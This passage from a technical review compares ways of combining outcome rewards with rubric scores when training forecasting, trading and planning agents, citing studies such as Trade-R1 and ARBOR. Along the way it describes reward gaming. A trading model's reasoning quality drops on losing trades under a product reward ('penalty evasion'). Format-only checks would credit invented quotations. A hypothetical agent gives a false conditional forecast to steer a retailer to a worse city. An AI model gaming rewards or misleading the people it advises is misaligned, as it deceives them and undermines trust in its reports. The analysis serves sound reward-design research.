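A developer can also use outcomes to decide which criteria enter the reward. Echo does this by comparing different models. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead compares rollouts by the same model on the same question, which is closer to what training requires.

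Their model solves mathematics problems and also reads a solution to propose criteria for judging the reasoning, such as avoiding needless detours. A separate, fixed model checks which rollouts meet each criterion. A criterion counts only if some rollouts meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The model earns a reward for the share of its proposed criteria that satisfy both conditions. When solving problems, it earns 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a reasoning score between 0 and 1, so a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

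Adding the rubrics to outcome training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 46.6% to 48.8% on a set of graduate-level science questions. It lowered accuracy on a set of medical questions from 38.3% to 36.5%. The gains for a 4-billion-parameter model were mostly smaller.

Two further experiments help explain the result. When Sheng and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for proposing good criteria, the correlation between the criteria and right answers stayed flat, and the solver increasingly satisfied every criterion. That version still beat outcome training but did worse than the full method. In the other experiment, the solver still improved when rewarded only with the reasoning score, but not when random scores replaced it. Outcomes still influenced the reasoning-score run, which Sheng and colleagues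 describe as free of outcome rewards, because the right answers determined which criteria counted.

#### A memory of reusable criteria

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to search agents, whose work is closer to a forecaster's: they answer factual questions that take several web searches. For each question, a language model compares the most accurate rollout with the least accurate and with the runner-up, then drafts criteria that might explain the differences. *ARBOR* keeps a criterion if its scores vary between rollouts and correlate with the accuracy of the answers.

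Once enough drafts have accumulated, the language model merges them into criteria that apply to any question. One of the most used criteria is about stopping once the evidence is sufficient and different sources agree. The system later drops criteria that no longer separate good rollouts from bad ones. At each step, a judge compares pairs of rollouts on two of the stored criteria. The system then subtracts the group's average from the scores and adds the result to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.1.

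Compared with GRPO on outcomes alone, this raised average accuracy by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 percentage points for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The same model scored the searches during training and judged this accuracy, but accuracy also improved under a different judge, and exact matches with the reference answer rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points. A version that discarded each criterion after one question instead of storing it did worse by 1.0 to 2.7 points, and one with a fixed checklist for each question did worse by 2.7 to 6.1.

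Liu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of rubric scores to groups in which every rollout gets the same outcome reward, since GRPO learns nothing from these groups when it uses outcome rewards alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model, adding rubric scores cut the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7% to 23.4%. Random scores would also make the rewards differ, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence that the differences are useful.

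Forecasters have less to gain here, because their Brier scores differ whenever their probabilities do. When all the rollouts give the same probability, the advantages depend only on the rubric scores. Standard GRPO would then scale up the differences in those scores to the usual size of advantages, however small the rubric weight.

#### Correlation when the answer involves chance

Both filters rely on questions with fixed answers. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested theirs where answers can't be checked. Forecasts can be checked, but only against outcomes that depend partly on luck, which breaks the filter.

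Suppose again that an event has a 70% chance, so that forecasts of 60% and 80% are equally good, and that half the rollouts give each. Only the 80% rollouts meet the useless criterion "sounds confident". The criterion's correlation with the Brier reward is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, the correlation averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, which is above the threshold of 0.2, so the filter would keep a criterion that rewards overconfidence.

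Dividing by the standard deviation causes the same error in GRPO. Covariance keeps the size of the differences, so it would average 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.07 = 0 here, and the criterion would fail. A developer adapting either filter to forecasting should therefore measure covariance, or the average difference in Brier score, over many questions.

### The forms compared

In the table, b stands for 1 − (p − y)² and g for 0.25 − (p − y)². The third column assumes that the judge doesn't see the outcome and that training maximizes the average reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

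| Form | Reward | Is the honest probability still best? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −(p − y)² + w × s | Yes, if the rubric score ignores the forecast or full marks are possible at every probability | The judge's preferences shift the forecast; tidy research can displace useful research |
| Multiplying a penalty | −s × (p − y)² | Yes, for a fixed rubric score above 0 | Worse reasoning earns more |
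| Multiplying a positive score | s × b | Yes, for a fixed rubric score above 0 | A judge that favours some probabilities shifts forecasts further than under addition |
| Different multipliers for gains and losses | g × (0.5 + s) or g × (2 − s) | Only at a rubric score of 0.75 | Well-rated forecasts become overconfident and poorly rated ones retreat towards 50% |
| Gate at 50% | −(p − y)², plus w × s if on the right side | Yes, for a fixed rubric score | Good reasoning earns nothing when the forecast is unlucky |
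| Addition with filtered rubrics | −(p − y)² + w × s, using only criteria that correlate with success | On the same conditions as addition | Correlation with chance outcomes can select criteria that reward overconfidence |

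## Combined rewards for trading and planning agents

A forecast doesn't change the event, so once a question resolves, a program can calculate what any other probability would have scored. An agent that trades or plans chooses an action, and the outcome shows only how that action turned out. For example, a retailer that opens a shop in Valencia never learns what the same shop would have earned in Porto.

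This is a problem for GRPO, which compares several rollouts on the same question. If four rollouts recommend four different cities and the retailer opens one shop, three of them get no outcome reward. Stock picking avoids the problem because prices are public. A program can look up the later return on every rejected share, as long as the agent's own trades would have been too small to move the price.

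Proper scoring rules score probabilities, so they can't be applied to an agent's choice itself. An agent that gives a share a 51% chance of beating the market and one that gives it 99% may both buy it, and they would then earn the same return. A developer who also wants honest probabilities has to ask for them and score them separately.

A trading agent's reward should also account for risk. If an investment gains 60% or loses 50% with equal probability, its average return is +5%, but one gain and one loss turn €100 into €80. An agent rewarded for its average return would still put all its money into this investment each time.

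GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes this worse. A share that gains 1% nine times in ten and loses 20% the tenth time loses 1.1% on average. If half the rollouts in a group buy it and half hold cash, the division gives the buyers an advantage of +1 nine times in ten and −1 the tenth time, for an average of +0.8. Training would then favour trades that usually make small gains but occasionally take large losses.

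### Picking shares from the news

Sun and colleagues argue that a model trained on returns alone will memorise the shares that did well during training and invent reasons for buying them. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to pick Chinese shares, both with and without a reward for reasoning. Each day the model reads about 30,000 tokens of news, market data and comments from executives and analysts. It also gets one of 15 investment styles, such as "dividend detective". Its market reward r is the return on its picks over the next ten days, minus both the return on the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies and 0.3% for trading costs.

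Judges become less reliable on very long texts, so a program first finds the passages that mention the chosen shares and keeps the most relevant ones. This cuts the judge's reading to about 10,000 tokens. The judge then gives three scores:

- factuality, for whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- deduction, for whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- consistency, for whether the decision fits the evidence

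The reasoning score s is their average, between 0 and 1. In one published example, the model must act as a turnaround specialist and find distressed companies with new managers. It writes repeatedly that there are no new managers in the day's news, but considers buying Webtoon and G. Willi-Food anyway because their earnings had jumped. That reasoning could score high on factuality, since the earnings figures are in the news, and low on deduction.

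None of the three scores measures whether a pick is likely to beat the market. A model could summarise a company's good results faithfully and draw a sensible conclusion from them after other traders had already pushed up the price.

Sun and colleagues compared four versions of the model: one with no further training, one trained on returns alone, one trained with the additive reward r + 2s, and one trained with the asymmetric reward, which multiplies profits by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s. They trained on Chinese data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested on Chinese and US shares from July to October 2025. The US shares were not in the training data. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations for the returns.

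| Version | Return, Chinese shares | Reasoning score | Hallucination rate | Return, US shares | Reasoning score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 0.897 | 1.9% | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 0.774 | 6.9% |
| Returns alone | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 0.437 | 22.5% | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 0.659 | 14.1% |
| Additive | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 0.956 | 0.4% | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 0.758 | 9.2% |
| Asymmetric | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 0.974 | 0.1% | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 0.777 | 8.0% |
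| Market index | 17.91% | | | 10.43% | | |

On Chinese shares, training on returns alone raised the return by 5 percentage points but halved the reasoning score and raised the hallucination rate twelvefold. Each combined reward prevented this damage without visibly lowering returns. This is the study's clearest result, but it may overstate the benefit. Sun and colleagues name only one judge, so the judge whose scores were used in training probably also scored those models in the test.

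The US results are much less favourable. The untrained model earned the most, and the asymmetric reward came first only among the trained versions. Its lead of 2.7 points over training on returns alone is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The untrained model's leads over the returns-only and additive versions are better supported, at 2.3 and 2.5 standard errors. The gains in reasoning didn't carry over to US shares either. With the asymmetric reward, the reasoning score was almost the same as before training, and the hallucination rate was slightly higher.

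These standard errors reflect only differences between training runs. All five runs traded over the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day holding periods. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model also beat Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese shares but lost to all three on US shares. A ranking that reverses between markets may reflect which kinds of share each model happened to favour more than it reflects skill.

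The results look even weaker after adjusting for risk. The Sharpe ratio divides the return above a safe interest rate by its volatility. The Chinese index had a ratio of 3.31, and the best of the four versions, the additive one, had 3.07. In the US, the index had 2.42 and the untrained model had 2.18. All four versions earned more than the index in both markets, but not enough to make up for their extra volatility.

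How the judge read the evidence seems to have mattered more than the formula used to combine the scores. When the judge read the full context at once, the asymmetric version's return on Chinese shares fell from 37.76% to 26.45%, and its reasoning score fell from 0.974 to 0.807. The additive and asymmetric rewards differed in return by less than 2 percentage points.

### Worse reasoning for smaller losses

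Sun and colleagues also tried the plain product r × s, under which worse reasoning reduces the penalty for a losing trade, just as it can reduce a Brier penalty. With this reward, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, compared with 0.966 on losing trades under the asymmetric reward. They call the lower scores on losing trades "penalty evasion".

The model writes its reasoning before it knows the result, so to reason worse only on losing trades, it would have to recognise risky picks in advance. For a given pick, the expected reward is s times the expected excess return, so poor reasoning raises the expected reward whenever that return is negative. After trading costs, this may be true of many picks. That would explain why the reasoning score was well below the untrained model's 0.897 even on profitable trades.

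Another possibility is that well-supported picks lose less often, which would produce a gap without any evasion. The asymmetric version offers some evidence against this, since its reasoning was almost as good on losing trades as overall, but its scores were so close to 1 that they left little room for a gap.

### Does the asymmetric reward reduce noise?

Sun and colleagues argue that the asymmetric reward reduces the variance of lucky profits, but their argument covers only profitable trades with worthless reasoning. Suppose a pick is pure luck and gains or loses 1 with equal probability. Its reward is 0.5 + s after a gain and −(2 − s) after a loss, where s is the reasoning score. These rewards are 2.5 apart for any s, whereas the raw returns are 2 apart, so the variance is (2.5/2)² ≈ 1.56 times as large as with returns alone.

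They also argue that the formula makes well-reasoned profits count for more by multiplying them by 1.5, but this multiplies the luck in those profits too. The formula could still help if poorly reasoned profits are mostly luck, because it gives them a third of the weight of well-reasoned ones. With losses it does the opposite, giving poorly reasoned ones twice the weight of well-reasoned ones. Whether it reduces noise overall depends on how luck is spread across good and bad reasoning, which the study didn't measure.

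The asymmetric reward can also pay for volatility. The following derivation is original here and does not come from *Trade-R1*. Suppose a pick has an expected excess return of zero, and a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Write E|r| for the average size of the return, ignoring its sign. Gains contribute half of this to the average return and losses take the same amount away, so the expected reward is

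(0.5 + s) × E|r|/2 − (2 − s) × E|r|/2 = E|r| × (s − 0.75).

When the reasoning score is above 0.75, this reward is positive and grows with the size of the price swings. The asymmetric version's reasoning score averaged 0.974 on Chinese shares. At that score, the expected reward is 0.67 for a share that typically moves 3% in ten days and 1.79 for one that typically moves 8%. The agent would do best choosing the more volatile share even if its expected return were almost 0.9 percentage points lower. When the reasoning score is low, the agent does better with less volatile shares.

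The published figures don't show that the trained model sought volatility. The asymmetric version's portfolio of Chinese shares fell by as much as 12.04% from its peak, compared with 10.86% for the version trained on returns alone. But the additive version's portfolio fell by 11.97%, even though its reward gives no bonus for volatility. The test portfolios also combined picks from many investment styles, which would hide much of the volatility of individual shares. Comparing the volatility of the shares that each version picked would be a better test.

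A developer can remove the incentive by dividing each share's return by its usual volatility before applying the formula. A typical move then counts the same for every share.

### Checking the format instead of the argument

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) adjusted returns for volatility in this way in *Trading-R1*, but their system is otherwise quite different from Trade-R1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a long investment case for one of 14 large US companies and funds, ending with one of five ratings from "strong sell" to "strong buy". To find the right rating, a program takes returns over 3, 7 and 15 days, divides each by its recent volatility and averages them. The top 15% of these averages count as "strong buy", the next 32% as "buy", and so on down to 3% for "strong sell". Once the right rating is known, the program can score all five possible ratings, so no results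 are unseen.

The reward is a weighted sum of scores for structure, evidence and the decision. Simple formatting rules, not a judge, produce the first two scores. A case with five to seven sections gets full marks for section count. Within a section, bullet points earn 0.4, headings 0.3, bold text 0.2 and tables 0.1. For evidence, each bullet point should give an opinion of 15 to 90 words, followed by a quotation in italics and a source in code formatting. The rules check that a quotation is present but not that it is accurate, so an invented quotation would score the same as a real one.

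The decision score is 1 for the right rating, 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength, and negative for most other errors. Xiao and colleagues intended to penalize mistaken optimism about 12% more than mistaken pessimism, because markets fall faster than they rise. Their published table does the opposite if its rows are the model's predictions, as labeled. A "strong sell" before a large rise then scores −2.25, while a "strong buy" before a large fall scores −2.

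This could change what an uninformed model learns. Given how often each label occurs, a model that rates every day "buy" would average −0.06 under the table as printed, the best score for any constant rating, while one that always rates "hold" would average −0.33. If the rows and columns are swapped, "hold" is slightly better, at −0.18 against −0.19 for "buy".

A more serious doubt is whether the labels used future prices. Xiao and colleagues describe them as based on future returns, but their published algorithm compares each day's price with earlier prices. If the training code did the same, the labels measured recent trends already present in the model's input, and the reward contained no outcome.

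Across five companies and one index fund from June to August 2024, the model's reported average return was 5.0%, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1, 1.8% for a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and 1.5% for one trained only with reinforcement learning. However, the project's data run to May 2025, so even with those three months held out, the model may have learned from later events which companies would prosper. The study also didn't test a version trained on the decision score alone, so it can't show whether rewarding structure and evidence improved the trades.

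Combining rewards too early may have harmed Trading-R0, the previous version of Trading-R1. The researchers mixed format and outcome rewards in a single stage of reinforcement learning. Training was unstable, and the model produced neither reliable decisions nor coherent arguments. For Trading-R1, they taught the model structure first, then evidence, then decisions, with supervised examples before each stage. They report no measurements that separate the effect of this order from their other changes, and they say the combined reward can still make training unstable.

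### Plans with no result to score

Many plans, such as research plans, take years to carry out, and most are never carried out. Testing every plan a model proposes would be slow and expensive, and in medicine it could harm patients.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) therefore left results out of the reward. The Meta-led team used language models to extract a research goal and ten rubric items from each of thousands of published papers. A 30-billion-parameter model then wrote a plan for each goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded it. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words or broke the required format.

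The grader could see the rubric and a reference solution, which the planner could not. This made checking a plan easier than writing one, so a model could usefully grade a later version of itself.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans that the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and expected it to lead to better research results in 73%. On average, they rated the trained model's plans 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original model's. But they found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in only 44%. Adding steps can make a plan more thorough, but the grader was poor at detecting when they also made it harder to carry out.

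Longer training would probably have made this worse. After about 120 steps, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Later plans also contained more unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, which they could choose only because they had a better judge to compare the grader with.

The rubrics contain some indirect information about results, since they come from completed studies and, for the machine learning goals, from studies that a leading conference accepted. But each paper shows only the approach its authors chose. For example, one goal asks for a way to improve the instructions that language models read when they use software tools, and its rubric requires "a trial-and-error methodology", which the goal doesn't mention. A planner with a different and better idea would lose that point, and nobody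 would find out that the idea worked. The experts judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, so most items are probably less restrictive than this one.

Financial research falls in between, because later events can show whether a report anticipated them. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent by having it write a report using only articles published before a cutoff date. The judge scores some rubric items on facts the agent could have found and others on what happened afterwards. The outcome therefore affects the score through the rubric, and the judge isn't blind to it.

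They also trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on 172 other questions. Its reward weighted a rubric score at 0.6 and a judge's score for coherence, support from sources and quality of the research process at 0.4. It included no profit or Brier score. The training criteria came from the same automated process as the test, so they may have included later events, but the researchers don't say whether they did. Training raised the overall test score from 32.4% to 32.8%, a gain smaller than the first figure's standard error of 0.8 points. The score on items about later events rose from 11.8% to 12.1%.

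Even with more training questions, such items would be a poor substitute for scored forecasts. They describe only things that happened, so a report can cover more of them by listing every plausible development. It loses no points for the predictions that fail, whereas a Brier score would penalise them.

### A reward for a business plan

A developer could combine these methods in a reward for business plans. None of the studies above tests this design, and the figures are invented.

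Suppose a bicycle retailer asks an agent whether to open its next shop in Valencia or Porto, or to wait. With the request, the retailer supplies ten yes/no questions that will resolve within three months, such as whether Valencia will extend its subsidy for electric bicycles and whether a rival will open in Porto. The agent writes four plans and must give a probability for all ten questions in each. A plan's outcome reward is the negative of its average Brier score. The retailer writes the questions because an agent that chose its own could fill the list with questions whose answers are almost certain.

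All ten questions resolve whatever the retailer decides, so all four plans get an outcome reward. It would be a mistake to add a question such as "If we open in Valencia, will the shop break even within a year?" and score it only if the retailer opens there, because the agent could get a better score by steering the retailer to the worse city. Suppose the agent believes the shop has a 50% chance of breaking even in Valencia and a 10% chance in Porto, and the retailer opens wherever the forecast is higher. If the agent forecasts honestly, the retailer opens in Valencia, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the agent says 5% for Valencia instead, the retailer opens in Porto, where an honest forecast of 10% has a better expected score of 0.09.

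The retailer could prevent this by sometimes choosing a city at random and giving more weight to the scores from unlikely choices, but few companies would accept a worse location to train a model. It is simpler to ask for the conditional forecasts and leave them out of the reward.

The rubric covers what the ten questions can't, especially the options that the retailer will reject. An outcome-blind judge could check whether the plan:

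- compares both cities with the option of waiting
- gives sources for rents, wages and expected sales
- makes a choice that follows from its own forecasts and costs
- states what results would lead the retailer to close the shop

The judge should give no credit for bold probabilities, since that could make a forecast other than the honest one earn the highest reward. If the plan for Valencia has an average Brier score of 0.16 and a rubric score of 0.8, and the plan for Porto has 0.20 and 0.9, a rubric weight of 0.2 gives them rewards of 0 and −0.02, so training would slightly favour the Valencia plan. With a weight of 0.5, it would slightly favour the Porto plan.

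Only one plan gets a payoff, and it arrives a year later, so GRPO can't compare it with payoffs from the other plans. The developer can instead compare it with an estimate made before the shop opened, much as PPO compares a reward with a predicted value. If the shop earns €150,000, the estimate was €120,000 and results for similar shops typically vary by €60,000, the payoff adds (150 − 120)/60 = 0.5 to the reward, multiplied by a weight the developer chooses. Someone other than the agent has to make the estimate, because the agent could set itself an easy target. Dividing by the typical variation keeps the agent from gaining simply by choosing ventures whose results vary more.

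A good payoff doesn't show that Valencia was the right choice, because the shop in Porto might have earned twice as much. One shop's profit also depends mostly on local luck, and the model will have changed by the time the profit is known. A retailer with only a few openings a year would probably do better to leave the payoff out of the reward and use it to check whether plans with higher rubric scores tend to earn more.

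## Noise, bias and the choice of weight

The bicycle retailer's Valencia plan scored higher than its Porto plan at a rubric weight of 0.2, but lower at 0.5. Choosing between such weights means comparing the error from luck in outcomes with the error from bias in the rubric. Luck averages out over enough resolved questions but bias doesn't, so the case for a rubric depends on whether a developer has that many questions.

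### How long luck lasts

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how often a flawed forecaster beats a perfect one. Every event in his example has a true probability of 50%. The perfect forecaster always answers 50% and scores exactly 0.25. The flawed forecaster always answers 40% or 60% and has a worse expected score, 0.26. On one question, luck typically moves the flawed forecaster's score by 0.1, ten times the 0.01 difference in expected scores. Over 100 questions, luck typically moves its average score by 0.01, the same size as that difference, and it still wins about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, it wins about 2% of the time.

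These figures come from a normal approximation, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same answer. The flawed forecaster gains 0.09 on the perfect one when the outcome it favors occurs and loses 0.11 when it doesn't, so it must favor the correct outcome in at least 56 of 100 events to score better. The chance of that is 13.6%, and the chance of a tie, at exactly 55, is 4.8%.

Assuming that every event is a coin toss also makes little difference. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The perfect forecaster won 87% of the time against one with errors of 10 points, so the less accurate forecaster won about 13% of the time.

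The size of the error matters much more. The penalty for a forecast grows with the square of its error, while the luck grows only in proportion to it. Halving the error therefore quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. Extending MacKay's calculation to smaller errors gives these figures:

| Forecaster's error | Questions until it wins 16% of the time | Questions until it wins 2% of the time |
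|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 400 |
| 5 points | 400 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 40,000 |

All these figures assume independent questions. Aldous also points out that real forecasters, unlike those in his simulation, read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Rollouts from a single model tend to share errors too. If they all overrate a bill's chances by about 10 points, GRPO, which compares them with one another, can correct the error only through the small differences between them.

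Turtel and colleagues and Mantic each trained on about 10,000 questions, which is more than enough to correct a 10-point error that affects every question. Results from outcome training support this. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tests five models, each trained with a different scoring rule, on 965 held-out questions. All five had better Brier scores than the untrained model, and the improvement was significant at the 1% level for four of them.

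But many bad habits affect only a few questions. Suppose a model trusts ministers' denials too much, and such denials matter in 1% of questions. Only 100 of 10,000 outcomes will then provide evidence about the habit. Even if it causes a 10-point error each time, there is roughly a 16% chance that the model will score better with the habit than without it. A judge could recognise the habit in every rollout where it appears. Noise is therefore a weak reason to use a rubric against general overconfidence, but a much better reason to use one against habits that affect few questions.

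### When a local score removes noise without adding bias

An ideal judge would score each stretch of research by how much it changed the expected final reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* proves that such a score would make training updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

Suppose a model spends one segment counting the declared votes on the bill. Its expected final reward, a negative Brier score, rises from −0.25 to −0.21 because it can now correctly forecast a 70% chance. The ideal score for the segment is the difference, +0.04.

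An outcome reward measured from the same starting point gives −0.09 + 0.25 = +0.16 if the bill passes and −0.49 + 0.25 = −0.24 if it fails. The average is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = +0.04, so both methods encourage the vote count equally on average, but the outcome reward discourages it whenever the bill fails, which happens three times in ten.

The general proof works the same way. Once the segment is finished, its text is fixed, and so is the direction in which training would change the model to make that text more likely. Only the final reward is still uncertain, and its average is by definition the expected reward after the segment. Replacing the final reward with that average therefore leaves the average update unchanged but removes the variation caused by later searches and by the event itself. In the example, this removes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.0336, which is a standard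 deviation of about 0.18, compared with a signal of 0.04.

Nobody can observe the +0.04. To calculate it, a judge would have to know both the bill's true chance (70%) and the forecast the model would go on to make. The theorem assumes a calibrated score, meaning one that equals the change in expected reward. The paper presents this calibration as a theoretical target and does not claim that SEIPH meets it.

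A sum of checklist points may not reflect how much a segment improves the forecast. A segment with specific queries, reputable sources and a tidy notebook could earn 0.8 under SEIPH without improving the forecast. If tidy segments get more undeserved credit than untidy ones, the model learns to be tidy. Giving every segment the same undeserved credit wouldn't matter, because training compares each score with a baseline.

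The paper also gives a bound for imperfect rubrics. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of a segment's update under the outcome reward, σ₂ the standard deviation under the ideal score, and b the typical error that the actual rubric adds. The rubric gives a more accurate update than the outcome whenever

b < σ₁ − σ₂.

If σ₁ is 0.20 and σ₂ is 0.05, the rubric can be wrong by up to 0.15 on a single update, nearly four times the +0.04 in the example. Averaging over n independent questions divides both standard deviations by √n but does not reduce a consistent error, so the limit on that error falls to 0.015 after 100 questions and 0.0015 after 10,000.

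The theorem applies to each segment separately, so it doesn't guarantee less noise in the update for a whole rollout, where errors in different segments may add up. It also assumes a fixed model. As the model improves, the same search may become more or less useful, and the ideal score changes too.

### A weight that falls as outcomes accumulate

A simple calculation shows how much a developer should rely on each signal. Suppose the aim is to estimate how much a habit, such as looking up base rates, improves the expected Brier score. Averaging over n resolved questions gives an unbiased estimate with variance v/n. The rubric gives an estimate with no noise but a bias of b. If the rubric's share of the combined estimate is λ, the expected squared error is

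(1 − λ)² × v/n + λ² × b².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best share:

λ = (v/n) / (v/n + b²).

The table uses b = 0.02 and v = 0.09. This value of v means that luck typically moves the measured benefit by 0.3 on a single question.

| Resolved questions | Best share for the rubric | Typical error, outcomes alone | Typical error, rubric alone | Typical error, combined |
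|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 225 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

The rubric should get most of the weight with 100 outcomes, but it adds almost nothing with 10,000. A developer who starts with few resolved questions should therefore lower the rubric's share as more resolve. Here n is the number of outcomes during the whole run that bear on the habit, so the rubric's share should fall more slowly for habits that rarely matter.

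The formula assumes that the rubric's errors are unrelated to the luck in the outcomes, which is easier to achieve when the judge can't see the outcomes. It also assumes that the rubric score has no noise and is in the same units as the Brier score. Noise in the judge's scores would reduce the best weight for the rubric, and so would any increase in bias as the model learns what the judge scores highly.

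A reward with a small squared error can still train the model in the wrong direction. Suppose a habit worsens the Brier score by 0.01, but the rubric, with its bias of 0.02, scores it as an improvement of 0.01. With 100 outcomes, a reward based on outcomes alone would favour the habit 37% of the time, while the combination with the smallest expected squared error would favour it 66% of the time. A biased rubric is much safer when it exaggerates the benefit of good habits than when it rewards bad ones.

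The least realistic assumption is that the developer knows the rubric's bias, b. Measuring it requires comparing the rubric with outcomes, which are subject to the same luck. To measure b to within about 0.01, the developer would need (0.3/0.01)² = 900 resolved questions. With that many questions, the rubric's best share would have fallen to 0.2.

This seems to me to weaken the usual case for hybrids more than the theorem strengthens it.

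The measurement is still worth making if the developer can reuse it. A rubric tested on 900 questions that resolve within a week could score forecasts about 2040, which have no outcomes to learn from yet. The developer would have to assume that the rubric's bias is about the same for distant events.

### What pay contracts suggest

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. An employer can pay for results, which depend partly on luck, or for behaviour, which is easier to observe but may not be what the employer values. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that strong rewards for measurable tasks draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. For instance, paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect what the tests leave out. Feltham and Xie (1994), in *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent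 Relations*, analyse both how closely a measure matches the employer's goal and how noisy it is. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, examines the trade-off between these two properties.

A small model in this tradition shows why a mixture can be best. A worker divides effort between research, which the employer values, and presentation, which the employer doesn't. Effort e on either one reduces the worker's welfare by e²/2. Results depend on research and luck. Because the worker dislikes risk, paying for results at rate α reduces welfare by a further α² × k/2, where k grows with the amount of luck. A checklist score gives research and presentation equal weight and doesn't depend on luck.

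With k = 3, the best contract based on results alone creates a surplus of 0.125, and the best one based on the checklist alone creates 0.25. Paying 1/7 per unit of results and 3/7 per checklist point creates about 0.29, more than either. If k falls to 0.03, the best checklist rate drops to about 0.03 and the rate for results rises to 0.94. As in the formula for λ, the distorted measure gets less weight as the accurate one becomes less noisy.

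The checklist is also less useful if it counts presentation twice as much as research. Paying for the checklist score alone then creates a surplus of only 0.1, less than paying for results with k = 3.

The comparison is limited because workers dislike risky pay and must be compensated for it in these contracts, while a language model needs no such compensation. With noisier rewards, the developer instead needs more training questions and computing time, so adding questions can solve much of the noise problem.

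### The weight GRPO actually applies

A developer who has calculated the right share can't just use it as the rubric weight. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so each component's influence depends on how much it varies there. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that components with high variance can dominate a summed reward whatever weights the developer intended.

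In the following example, the event happens and the reward is the negative Brier score plus 0.1 times the rubric score. The two groups have the same rubric scores, but the forecasts are close together in one group and far apart in the other.

| Rubric score | Close group: forecast | Outcome reward | Total | Spread group: forecast | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 68% | −0.102 | −0.012 | 20% | −0.640 | −0.550 |
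| 0.7 | 70% | −0.090 | −0.020 | 50% | −0.250 | −0.180 |
| 0.5 | 70% | −0.090 | −0.040 | 70% | −0.090 | −0.040 |
| 0.3 | 72% | −0.078 | −0.048 | 90% | −0.010 | +0.020 |

In the close group, the total reward ranks the rollouts exactly as the rubric does, although the rubric has only a tenth of the nominal weight. This happens because the weighted rubric scores vary 2.6 times as much as the outcome rewards. In the spread group, the weighted rubric scores vary less than a tenth as much as the outcome rewards, so the total follows the outcome.

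It is reasonable to rank the close group by rubric score, since one outcome is almost no evidence of whether 68% or 72% was the better forecast. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which causes a problem: the top rollout in the close group gets a larger advantage (+1.22) than the top rollout in the spread group (+0.94). Without the division, the largest advantage in the spread group is, in absolute value, about twenty times the largest in the close group.

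Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies differences in reward more when the two signals disagree. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives the variance of a total reward as the sum of its components' variances and the covariances between them. In the close group, outcome rewards are higher for the rollouts with lower rubric scores, so the covariance is negative. The total has a standard deviation of only 0.015, compared with 0.022 for the weighted rubric scores alone, so dividing by it produces larger advantages.

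With two rollouts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between them, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The rubric weight then matters only when it changes which rollout has the higher reward. With a weight of 0.2, a rubric lead of 0.1 outweighs any Brier advantage smaller than 0.02, and the update is as large as if the two rewards had been far apart.

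Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that reducing the weight may not help. He trained agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small extra reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every rollout in a group failed its task, the extra reward supplied most of the remaining differences. If its weight is w and its standard deviation is σ, the division turns w × (score − average) into

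w × (score − average) / (w × σ) = (score − average) / σ,

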